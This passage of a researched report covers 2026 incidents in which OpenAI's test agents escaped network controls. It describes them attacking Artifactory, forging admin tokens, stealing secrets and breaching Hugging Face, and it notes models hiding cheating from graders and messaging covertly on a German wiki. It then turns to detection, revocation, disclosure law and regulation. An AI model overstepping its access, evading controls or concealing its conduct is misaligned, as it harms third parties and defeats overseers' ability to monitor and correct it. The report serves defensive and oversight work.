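Blocking internet access can also give an agent a reason to look for a way out. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent spent a long time on it and eventually attacked Artifactory. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that it is blocked, would give agents less reason to try to get around the network controls.

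Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because the agents were trying to get further in. The repairs that match the weaknesses it identified are to isolate the workers, give each one less access, make its credentials expire sooner and block its route to the cloud service that supplied the computer's credentials. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a similar block for server-based agent software, and a proxy that refuses requests to internal addresses.

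Dividing a network into zones, as Hugging Face had done, adds little security if a machine in one zone stores the credentials for another. Each zone therefore needs credentials that machines in the other zones can't read.

### Which crossings would these defences have stopped?

The verdicts in this table are judgements based on published accounts, because nobody has rerun the incidents with the defences in place. All the cases are real intrusions or leaks except EchoLeak, which was a demonstration by researchers.

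| Defence | Crossing | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Context.ai to a Vercel employee's Google account | Stopped | A token for a few documents wouldn't have opened the whole account |
| Short-lived access tokens | Klue to customers' Salesforce records | Nothing | The intruder could generate new tokens |
| MCP's recipient check | Salesloft Drift to customers' Salesforce records | Nothing | The thieves used the tokens at the right service |
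| Tokens bound to their holder | Salesloft Drift to customers' Salesforce records | Stopped | Copied tokens would have failed unless the thieves also took the private keys |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Composio to customers' GitHub accounts | Slowed | The intruder might still have caught tokens in use |
| Exact pinned version | Trivy to LiteLLM | Stopped | The build system would have kept the clean scanner |
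| Delayed updates | TanStack to OpenAI employees' laptops | Stopped | OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the download |
| Package signatures | Red Hat's release process to npm users | Nothing | The malicious packages had authentic signatures |
| Workers without production credentials | A malicious dataset to Hugging Face's clusters | Stopped or slowed | The code would have needed another way out of the worker |
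| CaMeL | An outsider's email to company files (EchoLeak) | Stopped | This assumes a policy that covers links in the assistant's answers |
| AgentBound | Asana's MCP server to other customers | Nothing | The bug was in the supplier's own system |
| No direct internet access | OpenAI's test environment to the internet | Slowed | The agents went through the package service |

Four of the defences would not have helped in these incidents. Two of them, MCP's recipient check and package signatures, only check whether a token or package is genuine, and these were genuine because the attacker had stolen a legitimate token or taken over a release process. The defences that would have worked mostly limit what even a genuine token or package can do, or delay its arrival.

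### What official guidance asks for, and how much is tested

Government agencies and OWASP broadly agree on the remedies. OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. The remedy is to reduce all three and have a person approve the most consequential actions. The list also includes supply-chain weaknesses, which are weaknesses in the packages, models and plugins that an application relies on.

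To avoid the key and permission problems that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, a company has to give each agent its own expiring credentials and recheck the agent's permissions before sensitive actions. David C similarly advises putting limits outside the model.

The evidence behind this advice is uneven. Researchers have tested defences against prompt injection on benchmarks and AgentBound on malicious servers, but the case for narrow scopes and short-lived tokens rests mainly on reasoning and accounts of breaches. No published trial seems to compare companies that follow the guidance with similar companies that don't.

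Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences for MCP against a list of 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. They estimate that their own combination of four layers would cover 91%, but this is a theoretical count of the attacks it addresses, not a measured success rate. None of the three benchmarks they examined fully covers either compromised dependencies or tools that change after approval. These are among the most important attacks, and both can get past a careful first review.

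Default settings may matter more than advice, which has little effect if developers don't follow it. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts them all behind its own OAuth sign-in, so developers don't have to choose to require authentication. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no Smithery-hosted server that allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The 35% figure appears to come from only seven open servers out of about 20, so it is a rough estimate.

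## How are these incidents detected, contained and disclosed?

When defences fail, the damage depends on how soon someone notices the intruder, whether anyone can cancel the stolen access, and who warns the other organisations at risk. These jobs often fall to different companies. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's test agents from its systems about a week before OpenAI learned that they had been there.

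### Why a valid credential hides an intruder

Suppose a thief steals the engineer's GitHub token from an integration service and uses it to copy her company's private repository. GitHub's records show a valid token and a download that her agent could have made. GitHub doesn't know what she asked her agent to do, so it can't tell that nobody requested the download. Her company knows what she asked for but may never look at GitHub's records. The integration service has no record of the download, because the thief went straight to GitHub.

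Detecting an intruder depends on noticing something unusual, such as the time of access, the volume of data or the network address. After its breach, Composio published 24 addresses the attacker had used so that customers could search their own records for them. Customers can't use the list to find activity from new addresses if the attacker switches.

An intruder inside a company's systems can be just as hard to see. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, points out that commands run through a compromised worker can look like normal activity by the worker's service account. Signs of the Hugging Face intrusion could appear in the records of individual computers, the clusters and the cloud provider, and a single entry might mean little by itself.

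Elastic recommends alerts for a few actions that suggest a compromise, such as a dataset worker opening a command shell or collecting credentials, even when a trusted program performs them. Elastic demonstrated its own product on a replay built from public reports and mock data, which doesn't show that the product would have caught the real attack.

Hugging Face's responders also noticed habits unusual in a human attacker. The agents repeated commands that had already worked, followed skilled steps with malformed ones, and left benchmark names in their searches. Elastic treats these habits as useful context for an investigator but not as grounds for automatically blocking a program.

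### OpenAI's early alerts

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about the July 2026 intrusion, and for a week neither knew that the other was investigating the same agents.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert shows agents scanning the research network; staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents control the internal package service | |
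| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | The agents' attack continues unnoticed | The intrusion takes place, and staff detect and stop it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to start shutting down the test | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

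According to OpenAI, responders investigated the 27 June alert, traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One likely explanation is that people expect hostile activity from a hacking test, so they can easily mistake a real attack for a successful exercise.

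The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before and kept it for more than a week. Their activity overloaded the service and brought it down late on 4 July. While restoring it, staff found an unauthorised user and add-ons that could run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog.

OpenAI adds that responders had linked the June activity to the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board or its importance at that time. The information had not passed between groups within the company, before any other organisation was involved.

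### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. The models connected several alerts, none of which revealed the attack on its own. The agents first read a worker's private files early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recovered action was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face's first notice doesn't give the time of detection, but the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

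To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

During the response, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal container that the agents had used as a base. According to the extracts that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face matched these logs with its own records to reconstruct the attack. Its detailed account therefore relied partly on evidence from a machine that neither company owned.

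OpenAI's next useful alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned attacks on its own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores.

The link to Hugging Face emerged the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered the matching credentials when it asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

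OpenAI now uses models to monitor other models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second part of this change may matter more, because people investigated the June alert and then allowed the test to continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to do so. But the rule would have made a difference only if the system had classed the activity as serious. OpenAI also based its claim about earlier detection on a review of an attack it already understood.

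There is little independent evidence on why OpenAI didn't act sooner. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated and responded.

### When AI models refuse to help the defenders

Hugging Face needed to work out which of the agents' thousands of actions had done damage and which were decoys. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

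Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped decode most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Because it ran internally, the stolen credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had switched off its filters for the agents, so the attackers had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it doesn't consider the imbalance an argument against safety filters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns against assuming that response tools will accept real attack material. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to switch models during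 an emergency, but a small company might not.

### Why revoking stolen access takes days

Composio's breach in May 2026 showed how much work remains after an intruder loses access to the original system. Its advice became broader as it learned more:

- On 21 May, it told customers to check their GitHub activity during an eight-hour period that morning.
- Early on 23 May, it warned that its own API keys might have leaked and told all customers to replace them.
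- That afternoon, it recommended that customers ask their users to revoke every connected account.
- At 11 p.m. Pacific time, it began deleting every API key created before 11 p.m. the previous day.

A customer who followed only the first notice would have left many potentially stolen credentials active. Deleting the old Composio API keys removed that risk for those keys, but applications that still used them stopped working. Customers had about 18 hours between the first warning about the keys and their deletion.

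Composio revoked access tokens for about 100 applications. It also contacted more than 50 providers, including Notion, HubSpot and OpenAI, so they could find and cancel exposed credentials. It needed the providers' help because many of the accounts belonged to its customers' users, whom Composio often could not reach directly.

Composio couldn't revoke just under 5% of connections. That could be as many as 85,000, if the percentage is a share of the roughly 1.7 million active connections that its other figures imply. Most of these were probably not stolen, since Composio lists only 5,042 leaked connections, but to be safe, their owners had to cancel the access themselves.

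Providers' rules created some of the obstacles. Google, for example, refuses Composio's requests to revoke certain tokens when a company's administrator has approved the application for its staff, or when someone has deleted or disabled the application's OAuth registration. In both cases the token can remain valid, so a supplier that deletes its registration after a breach may make the stolen tokens harder to revoke.

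### Why deleting a connection may not cancel its token

The Delete button beside the engineer's GitHub connection may remove only the service's own copy of the token, as at Hyperagent. In that case, GitHub still has her approval on record, so a stolen copy keeps working until the token expires or GitHub revokes it.

Composio warns customers about this and offers a separate function that asks the provider to revoke the token. The engineer should use that function before deleting the connection, because a service that has deleted its copy of the token may have nothing to send to the provider.

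Revoking a token also doesn't help if the intruder can make new ones. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found signing material left in the service's storage and forged a new administrator token. After such an intrusion, responders have to replace the signing key as well as the tokens made with it. OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

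### Who has to tell whom?

Data breach laws usually place duties on the company that lost the data. They don't necessarily require an AI agent's developer to report that the agent broke into someone else's system.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

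- Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model that results in death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved no reported death or injury. The fourth kind seems closest, because OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automatic graders. But OpenAI reports that these attempts did not affect the logs its graders and monitors relied on. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

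At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to tell the state, but not the public or Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to people, property or the environment.

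It's disputed whether these duties cover a model that is still being tested. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

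The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires operators in certain sectors, including cloud computing, to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. But this duty falls on the operator whose service suffers the incident, so it wouldn't by itself make an AI developer report what its agents did to another company.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps, but only between the companies that sign them. Composio could notify Hyperagent, its customer, and Hyperagent could notify its own users. OpenAI happened to be a Hugging Face customer, which gave it a reason to get in touch after the announcement. But a stray agent can break into a company that has no relationship with the agent's developer, as Anthropic's agents did.

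### Incidents that developers miss or keep to themselves

A reporting duty also works only if the developer notices the incident. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

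OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A less dramatic incident took longer to emerge. During the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an inactive German wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts, which outside researchers found.

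OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident quickly enough.

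On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of these complex cases.

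Complex cases need more time, especially when publication could reveal an unfixed flaw. But a quick warning matters most when a case affects another company. The deadline for privately telling the victim could be much shorter than the deadline for publishing a full account.

### What regulators have done

In the United States, officials have mainly used consumer-protection law. Fifteen states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI in early August to demand more information. They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the intrusion, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would share its technical report with the relevant authorities. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation.

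The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had begun its own inquiry that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October, and each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month over alleged consumer-protection violations.

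Consumer-protection law lets these officials obtain internal records, including ones that could explain OpenAI's decision on 27 June. But it doesn't fit the intrusion itself well, because the main victim was another company. Schneier asked in August why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. One obstacle is that the Act generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

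The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. In early November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specifically how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

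The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.
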